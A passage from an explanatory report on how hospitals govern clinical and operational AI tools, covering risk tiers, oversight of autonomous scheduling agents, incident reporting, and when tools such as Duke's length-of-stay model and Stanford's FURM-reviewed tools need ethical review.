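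Sorting by label works worst here, because the product is still classed as operational software and nothing prompts another review. Sorting by consequence would put it in the right tier if someone reassessed it. KHI tells hospitals to reclassify tools as their scope changes, and Joyce and colleagues advise a new review when the tool or its risk plan changes. But in this example the software hasn't changed, so a hospital that waits for a notice from the vendor won't know to reclassify it.

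Joyce and colleagues want each entry in the inventory to record at least the tool's purpose, its intended users, the conditions of use and the person accountable for it. They also advise hospitals to track how people use each tool. If the inventory lists five bed managers as the forecast's intended users and the EHR's access log shows that 140 doctors opened it last month, the hospital can see within minutes that the forecast is reaching people it wasn't meant for, which the log alone would not show.

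The log wouldn't show that a manager was copying the scores into a spreadsheet to rank doctors. To find uses like this, the person accountable for the tool has to ask its users every few months what they do with the output.

### When software acts by itself

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of steps, such as finding patients who may not attend, cancelling their appointments and offering the slots to others. A predictive model only gives a clerk a score. Suppose a clerk cancels 40 doubtful appointments a day after checking each one, and an agent cancels 2,000 a night. If both are wrong 1% of the time, the clerk wrongly cancels two appointments in a five-day week and the agent wrongly cancels 20 every night. Both do the same clerical work, but with the agent far more patients may miss care before anyone notices.

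Most health systems are still preparing for AI agents. McHugh and Higley (2026) write in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* that only 3% had deployed agents, while 88% of the organisations in Imprivata's survey were preparing for them. Deepti Pandita, the chief AI officer of UCI Health in California, said in Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026) that UCI Health was already rebuilding the governance it set up in 2023. Its current rules assume that a person reviews the output, which may not be true of future systems.

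Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, reported in October that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health in Indiana and other health systems were still ruling out some uses of AI. Neal Chawla, chief medical information officer at WakeMed in North Carolina, told Becker's Hospital Review that WakeMed had not yet deployed any AI that would reach a patient without a person in between.

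WakeMed's practice is simple to check, but it misses some risks. An agent that rewrites the nursing rota never contacts a patient, but it can still harm patients by leaving a ward understaffed. Putting a person between the tool and the patient also gives limited protection if that person approves 300 actions an hour. Joyce and colleagues accept that people needn't review every output of an agent if strict risk thresholds force a review when it matters. They also warn that automation bias weakens any human check.

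The grid for medical software places software in a higher category when it acts instead of advising, and hospitals could tier agents the same way. For clerical work, a hospital could approve each action separately. An agent might be allowed to send reminders freely, move an appointment by a day if the patient agrees, and cancel a scan only with a staff member involved. Tiers based on labels would not separate these actions, because all three are scheduling.

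### Hospitals with few staff

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. They doubt that many of these hospitals could do the independent bias audits and continuous monitoring that the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend. These recommendations aren't a condition of accreditation, but courts may still use them to judge whether a hospital took reasonable care. Courts may also take a hospital's limited resources into account.

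KHI's time estimates for the core sections of its policy template add up to between seven and a half and eleven hours for one person, not counting meetings and gathering information. For small hospitals, KHI suggests that the chief executive approve high-risk tools, the compliance lead keep the inventory, the IT manager handle security, a clinical leader watch for harm, and someone in human resources record training. One person may hold several of these roles, so KHI advises naming a backup.

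Running the scheme is harder. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some CIOs are reining in AI* describes a single-hospital system that has far fewer people than larger systems but has to support many of the same technologies. Its technology chief relies on advice from peers. CHCANYS, New York's association of community health centres, has noted that such centres also have little bargaining power with vendors. Even among health systems generally, fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing AI, according to Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*.

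Even with more staff, a small hospital would still have too few cases to measure an alert's accuracy well in a single year. Suppose a 25-bed rural hospital has 20 sepsis cases a year and its alert catches 12 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 81%. The hospital would need several years of data to tell a good alert from a poor one.

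Palmieri and colleagues would prefer an authoritative body to do much of the work of evaluating AI tools once, so that each hospital doesn't have to repeat it. They argue that hospitals don't test every new doctor's competence from scratch because state agencies license doctors, but no such agency exists for AI. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms, but the Trump administration opposes the idea. One concern is that a coalition with so many companies in it could protect the dominant vendors.

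Central testing would be most useful for evaluating the model itself, but it couldn't replace local checks, because even a good sepsis model may need a different threshold at each hospital. Small hospitals could pool their results instead. The American College of Radiology already collects data on some AI tools from participating organisations and reports back to each one, and Joyce and colleagues see this registry as an example for others.

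Until such help exists, KHI advises hospitals to ask vendors whether they have tested the tool in small or rural hospitals and to record the answer, even if it is "not tested". KHI also warns against treating sparse local data as a sign of low risk, since people who live far from care may use it less even when they need it just as much. A small hospital that has the resources for only one thorough review has good reason to start with its sepsis alert. It has less reason to review everything else lightly, because it may have only two nurses on a night shift and is least able to cope with a scheduling tool's mistakes.

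### Tracking incidents

Hospitals assign a tier by estimating future harm, so they need incident reports to check whether the estimate was right. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary system for reporting safety events. When someone flags a report, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, along with the people responsible for the tool. Even when nobody was hurt, the reviewer records how severe the event was, what caused it and how to prevent another. A separate log collects complaints about fairness or usability, and dashboards show leaders which tools and locations have the most problems.

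Nurses don't have to learn a new system if the hospital uses the existing one. But the flag works only if the person reporting knows that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that staff often don't know, and that AI tools, especially those in lower-risk categories, are largely invisible to patients. Patients and families are traditionally among the first to notice harm, so hospitals lose one of their best sources of warning.

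Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals could monitor lower-risk tools through occasional reviews and simple user feedback, such as a thumbs-down button. That suits a tool whose users can see its mistakes, but not a model that predicts missed appointments, whose harms seldom appear in safety reports. Managers may take the lack of reports as proof that they put the model in the right tier. For operational tools, hospitals need to check routine records, such as waiting times, readmissions and missed nursing care.

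The Joint Commission and CHAI also ask hospitals to report AI-related events confidentially to an independent organisation, which could spot a fault that appears only once in each of 50 hospitals. Reporting is voluntary, and hospitals can report only the incidents they recognise.

### Evidence that tiers protect patients

No study appears to have shown that patients are safer in hospitals that sort their AI tools into tiers, or that one way of sorting is safer than another. Duke's experience with 52 models shows that a large health system can run such a process, but not how much harm the process prevented. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* compares governance frameworks by how much of a tool's life cycle they cover, not by their effect on patients.

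Joyce and colleagues based their paper on a workshop in September 2025 and on conversations with health systems, developers and regulators. They found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. They present the Duke Health programme, where Economou works, as an example, but do not report how many incidents it has found or how many injuries it has prevented. The paper is good evidence of what experts think hospitals should do.

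A hospital could test its tiers by choosing five low-tier tools at random each year and giving them the full review. At the invented hospital above, this would take only 180 extra hours. If the reviewers found a serious problem in two of the five, the hospital would know that it was putting too many risky tools in the low tier. Several hospitals could also classify the same 30 tools separately and compare their answers. If they often disagreed, a tool's tier would depend partly on which committee classified it.

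### A minimum for each tier

In the absence of such evidence, hospitals have to rely on published advice. This table combines it into a minimum for each tier, where the tier depends on the harm a tool could do and how far its output determines what staff do:

| Tier | Before launch | After launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Vendor's evidence and known limits, a check for bias, a local test or pilot, and written approval from clinical, IT and compliance leaders | Comparison of outcomes between groups at least every six months, and limits that trigger a pause | KHI; Joyce and colleagues for the limits |
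| Moderate | Vendor's evidence for the intended use, and a test on local data | Periodic checks of accuracy and bias | Joint Commission and CHAI |
| Low | An inventory entry with purpose, users and a named owner | User feedback and occasional reviews | Joyce and colleagues |

Duke's process adds a period of silent running for high-tier predictive models. For alerts, KHI also recommends reviewing their number and staff responses every six months. The Joint Commission and CHAI don't define "periodic", but once a year is a reasonable minimum, since KHI recommends reviewing the whole AI policy that often. Whether a use is fair enough to allow at all is a question for ethical review.

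Hospitals should base the tier on how a tool is used as well as on the software itself. For a model that predicts missed appointments, the low tier may be enough if clerks only phone patients to offer help, but using it to double-book appointments requires at least the moderate tier. If an AI agent uses the model to cancel appointments overnight, the model belongs in the high tier, and the hospital should test the agent on past bookings before it can cancel anything.

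## When a tool needs ethical review

An ethics committee will probably never see an operational tool, whatever risk tier the hospital gives it. In the United States, the committees with legal power to stop a project are institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect people who take part in research. Hospitals also have clinical ethics committees, but these mostly advise on individual patients' care, such as whether to continue life support. A hospital that installs software to fill its appointment slots usually isn't doing research or deciding one patient's treatment, so neither kind of committee gets involved.

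### Where research begins

The federal policy on research with people, known as the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Generalisable knowledge is knowledge meant to be useful beyond the place that produced it. In its guidance on quality improvement, HHS tells hospitals to ask four questions in order:

1. Is the activity research?
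2. Does it involve human subjects, meaning living people whom the researchers deal with directly or whose identifiable private information they obtain?
3. Does it qualify for an exemption?
4. If not, does HHS conduct or support it, or has the institution otherwise committed itself to following the rules?

HHS notes in its training material that many institutions apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, whoever funds it. But most quality improvement doesn't count as research, so the rule doesn't apply. One example in HHS guidance is a group of hospitals that introduces a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, then checks patients' charts to see whether errors have fallen. The hospitals don't need IRB approval or the patients' consent.

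Some projects are harder to classify. Under the guidance, whether anyone plans to publish doesn't determine whether a project is research. Introducing an untested treatment partly to gather scientific evidence about it may count as research. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* lists other signs of research, including random assignment, a rigid protocol and funding from a company with an interest in the results.

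Testing a medical device can also require IRB review under the FDA's own definition of research, which Marshall University gives alongside the HHS one. The FDA definition covers experiments that use a "test article", such as a new device, on people. A hospital that tries out an experimental sepsis alarm may therefore need IRB approval even if it only wants to know whether the alarm works on its own wards. The FDA definition doesn't apply to bed-planning software, because that isn't a device.

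These rules can produce odd results. Suppose two hospitals start double-booking patients who have high no-show scores. The first simply switches the software on. The second randomly assigns clinics either to double-book these patients or to phone them instead, then compares the waits so that other hospitals can learn from the results. Only the second is clearly doing research, yet its double-booked patients face the same waits as those at the first hospital and benefit from having the harm measured.

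### Duke's surgical length-of-stay model

One example comes from Duke University's health system. *Development of Multiservice Machine Learning Models to Predict Postsurgical Length of Stay* (Zaribafzadeh, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, built from records of 63,574 planned operations, that predicts how long a patient will stay after surgery. It makes the prediction when staff book the operation, and sorts stays into short (up to one day), medium (two to four days) and prolonged (five days or more). A second model predicts whether the patient will go home or need further care, such as in a nursing facility. The two models had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.88.

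Duke's IRB ruled the study exempt, meaning that it was research, but of a kind that the rules excuse from ordinary review. The paper doesn't name the exemption, but a likely candidate is the one for studies of health information that federal privacy law already protects. *Applying the new HIPAA Exemption*, from PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, calls this exemption "a dream come true" for researchers and review boards.

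The ruling was reasonable, because studying old records can breach patients' privacy but can't delay anyone's operation. The other risks begin when a hospital acts on the predictions. Zaribafzadeh and colleagues plan to run the models silently first, and want them to support scheduling, bed planning and earlier discharge planning. They suggest, for example, not booking short-stay patients on Fridays, because the weekend could delay their discharge. A hospital short of beds could use the same model to postpone patients likely to stay a long time, who may be older or frailer. Neither use would need IRB review unless the hospital also made it a research project.

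An ethics reviewer would have had useful questions about the model's errors. It predicted a short stay for about one in ten patients who stayed five days or more, and those patients could miss early help with going home. The researchers tried adding ZIP codes, the input that caused problems in Chicago, but they didn't improve the predictions. The paper reports no results by race or type of insurance, so readers can't tell whether the errors affect some groups more than others.

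A long review would also have delayed a tool that could improve on the staff's estimates. Staff had entered an expected discharge date before the day of surgery for only 18% of patients. In those cases, the staff's dates put 38% of patients in the right category, compared with 60% for the model.

Gupta and colleagues report that the institutional review board at the University of California's health system in Davis and Sacramento exempted a study of the system's care-management model from review and consent. The health system's own team still checked the model for unfairness.

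### The argument over the boundary

The distinction between research and practice goes back to the Belmont Report of 1979, in which a US national commission set out principles for research on people. The commission described practice as care meant to help the individual patient, and research as work meant to produce knowledge that will mostly help others. Research subjects therefore need extra protection from people who may put the study first.

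In two 2013 articles in the *Hastings Center Report*, Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and four colleagues argued that the distinction between research and treatment is a poor guide to the risk patients face. A doctor may prescribe one of two common drugs for years without anyone knowing which is better, and no committee will object. If the doctor randomly assigns patients to the same two drugs to find out, an institutional review board has to review the study, even if the patients face no greater risk than before.

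Faden and Kass proposed a framework for learning health systems, which constantly study their own care and use the results to improve it. The framework judges each activity by its effects on patients, whether or not it counts as research. It includes duties to avoid imposing non-clinical risks and burdens, to reduce unjust inequalities in health, and to keep learning. A wait caused by double-booking would count as a non-clinical burden.

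The argument for ethical review is even stronger for operational AI than for ordinary treatment. The Belmont Report's distinction between research and practice relies on doctors to protect patients outside research, because a doctor's aim is the patient's welfare. Software that fills appointment slots or frees up beds serves the organisation. The patients it affects have neither an IRB to protect them nor, in many cases, a doctor who knows that the software influenced their care.

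Critics worry that wider review would delay useful changes, and they point to a well-known project in Michigan. More than 100 intensive care units there adopted a checklist of simple steps, such as washing hands, to prevent infections from tubes placed in large veins. Infections fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007 the HHS office that oversees research ruled that the project had been research and should have had proper IRB review. The dispute interrupted the work until early 2008, when the office allowed it to continue. Peter Pronovost, the doctor who led the project, was one of Faden and Kass's co-authors.

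The Michigan case is evidence against reviewing everything, but also against the current rule for what needs review. The office stepped in because the hospitals were collecting data systematically, not because the checklist was dangerous. Under a risk-based approach, reviewers would have cleared the checklist quickly and spent their time on something else.

Somebody still has to judge the risk, which takes time, and IRBs may not be the best groups to do it. Their members are mostly experts in study design and consent, and few will know how a bed manager uses a forecast. When a project is research, though, the delay needn't be long. Under the HHS guidance, one board member can review certain minimal-risk studies alone, and a board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm patients' rights or welfare, and the study couldn't practicably be done without it.

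### How Stanford reviews its tools

Stanford Health Care requires a review of every AI system that anyone proposes to use there, whether or not research is involved. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe the process. FURM stands for "fair, useful, and reliable AI models", and an assessment has three stages:

1. **What and why.** Reviewers define the problem and draw a diagram of who will do what with the output. They simulate how much the tool could help with the staff available, project its costs and income, and look for ethical problems.
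2. **How.** They work out how to train or install the model, who will own it, and who will pay for it.
3. **Impact.** They plan a silent trial, then a live one, and decide what to monitor and when to update or retire the tool.

For the ethical part, reviewers interview the model's developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and sometimes managers and IT staff. The questions cover seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm, and patients' autonomy. They include what patients should be told about the model and whether it could raise their costs. The reviewers look especially for "value collisions", where groups disagree about how the tool should work. They then suggest changes, and a committee of senior leaders decides which tools to take further.

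Callahan and colleagues report on the first six tools:

| Tool | Patients a year | Could it pay for itself? | An ethical concern | Went ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for narrowed arteries in the limbs | 1,400 | Yes | It was meant to find missed cases among women and non-white patients, but most of those screened would be white | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from existing scans | 5,800 | Yes | Nobody had settled who would act on the scores | No |
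| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | Help might go to people who already seek care readily | No |
| Spotting heart attacks in the emergency department | 150 | No | Other patients might find it harder to get a heart tracing | No |
| Improving inpatient records and billing codes | 35,000 | Yes | Patients' own bills could rise | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis that begins in hospital | 2,700 | No | Nobody had tested it in a clinical setting | No |

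The only operational tool, which handles records and billing codes, would affect more than three times as many patients as the other five combined. It could cost those patients money, yet a hospital that decided how closely to review tools by whether they were labeled clinical or operational might have given it the lightest review. Stanford's reviewers identified the financial risk, but the paper doesn't explain what the hospital did about it before going ahead.

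The ethical findings don't seem to have stopped any of the six tools. The reasons Callahan and colleagues give for holding back three of them concern money or the small number of patients who would benefit. They observe that leaders favour projects whose ethical problems can be monitored or fixed by changing the workflow. It may be right that none of these six was stopped on ethical grounds, but a hospital that copies the process should make sure its reviewers can also recommend refusing a tool on those grounds.

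The published sample report, on the artery-screening tool, also shows how limited an ethical review can be. The reviewer interviewed only the people leading the tool's design, and acknowledged that the review included nobody else's views. The review still raised good points, including a warning that once a risk score is in a patient's record, other people will want to use it for purposes nobody planned (function creep). But the designers are the people least likely to know how a tool will affect a patient who distrusts the hospital, or a nurse who has to explain the score.

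Assessments are also slow. Stanford's team can complete one stage a month, and each assessment has three stages, so it can fully assess four tools a year. At that rate, the hypothetical 60-tool hospital from the discussion of risk tiers would need 15 years. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who created the ethical part of FURM with the anaesthetist and ethicist Danton Char, says in Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024) that if a process isn't workable, people are "just not going to do it". Wells, Nguyen and McWilliams (2025), in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, want evaluation to be rigorous without being slow.

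Stanford has already tried a shorter version. When staff wanted a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, the team reviewed only the ethics, skipping the simulation and financial projections so that a pilot could begin. The same approach would suit many operational tools. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticises FURM for lacking a specific test of the model's performance in its final decision. That criticism is fair for FURM as a whole, but a performance test wouldn't have revealed that the billing tool could raise patients' costs.

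### Different questions for different tools

The main ethical questions about clinical tools are familiar from medicine. Reviewers ask whether patients need to give consent, whether the tool is safe, and who is responsible if a doctor follows bad advice or ignores good advice. Consent isn't always necessary, and the Swedish breast-screening trial did not ask for it in writing.

Operational tools raise questions that doctors and researchers are less used to asking. The first is how to divide limited resources fairly, because a tool that gives one patient a case manager or a convenient slot leaves less for someone else. Asking each patient for consent can't settle this, since only those at the front of the queue would agree.

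Money can put the interests of an insurer or hospital in conflict with the patient's. The insurer that stops paying for a nursing home is the clearest case, but a hospital can face a milder version whenever an early discharge frees a bed. Clinical tools can create the same conflict. Stanford's financial analysts found that much of the projected profit from the artery-screening tool would come from testing patients it had flagged by mistake, and they warned that insurers might object. The ethical section mentioned higher costs and unnecessary procedures, but not that the hospital would profit from the software's errors.

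Staff are also affected, and are easy to leave out of a review. The National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for AI recommends that oversight teams include ethicists and patient representatives as well as clinicians and data scientists. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, point out that the code never explicitly mentions nurses, the largest group of health workers. A nurse-scheduling program, for example, would be hard to review properly without asking nurses about it. Cary and colleagues want hospitals to give nurse leaders protected time for this work. Nurses who work many shifts in a row are unlikely to volunteer for a committee in their own time.

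Patients may also have no way to find out about an operational tool or contest its output. A patient who disagrees with a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion, but one who waits because of a no-show score can see only that the clinic is busy.

### Do patients want to be told?

In a US survey that Jodyn Platt, Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2024, most adults considered it important to be notified when AI plays a part in their care. But no published survey appears to have compared how much people want to be told about clinical and administrative tools.

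The closest evidence is the 2021 survey in which US adults were far less comfortable with a model that predicts unpaid bills than with one that helps diagnose stroke. This suggests that patients would want to know about administrative tools at least as much as clinical ones. It is only indirect evidence, because people can dislike a tool without wanting to be told about it, or welcome one and still want to know that it exists. California's law on AI-written messages reflects the opposite priority, since it exempts messages about appointments and bills.

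Notifying patients about every tool would not help them much. During one hospital stay, separate programs might score a patient for sepsis, falls, discharge and nursing needs, and few people would read four notices. A hospital could publish a list of all its tools and save individual notices for cases where a score changes what a patient receives or pays. Gupta and colleagues asked patients how best to explain their algorithm to them, and in their framework they recommend also telling people how well a model works for patients like them. A notice should name someone who can correct a mistake, so that patients can do something about a wrong score.

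Managers could also draft the notice before launch, even if they don't intend to send it. For double-booking, it might read, "We have booked a second patient into your appointment time because our software predicts that you won't come." If a manager would be embarrassed to send that, it is a good reason to ask for an ethical review.

### Features that should trigger a review

A hospital should hold an ethical review of a tool, even when no research is involved, if any of these is true:

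- The tool helps decide which patients get something scarce, or which patients bear a burden such as a longer wait.
- The hospital saves or earns money when patients get less care, more tests or higher bills.
- The tool sets staff workloads, or managers use it to judge individual employees.
- The output changes how staff treat a particular patient, who is unlikely to know about it or has no practical way to challenge it.
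- Staff want to use an approved tool for a new kind of decision.

A bed forecast that a manager is free to ignore has none of these features, so it can go ahead without an ethical review. Stanford's billing tool has the second feature, and nurse-scheduling software has the third. Double-booking patients based on a no-show score has the first and fourth, and would also have the second if the extra visits brought in money.

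For most operational tools, one review meeting would probably be enough if it includes a patient representative, someone who will work with the tool, and someone from outside the department that wants it. These reviewers should be able to refuse the tool or set conditions. For the billing tool, they might ask the hospital to compare patients' out-of-pocket costs before and after launch, and to check a sample of the higher bills against the care patients received. To limit delay, the hospital could give the reviewers two weeks. If they miss that deadline, it could let the department start with a small trial that is easy to reverse.
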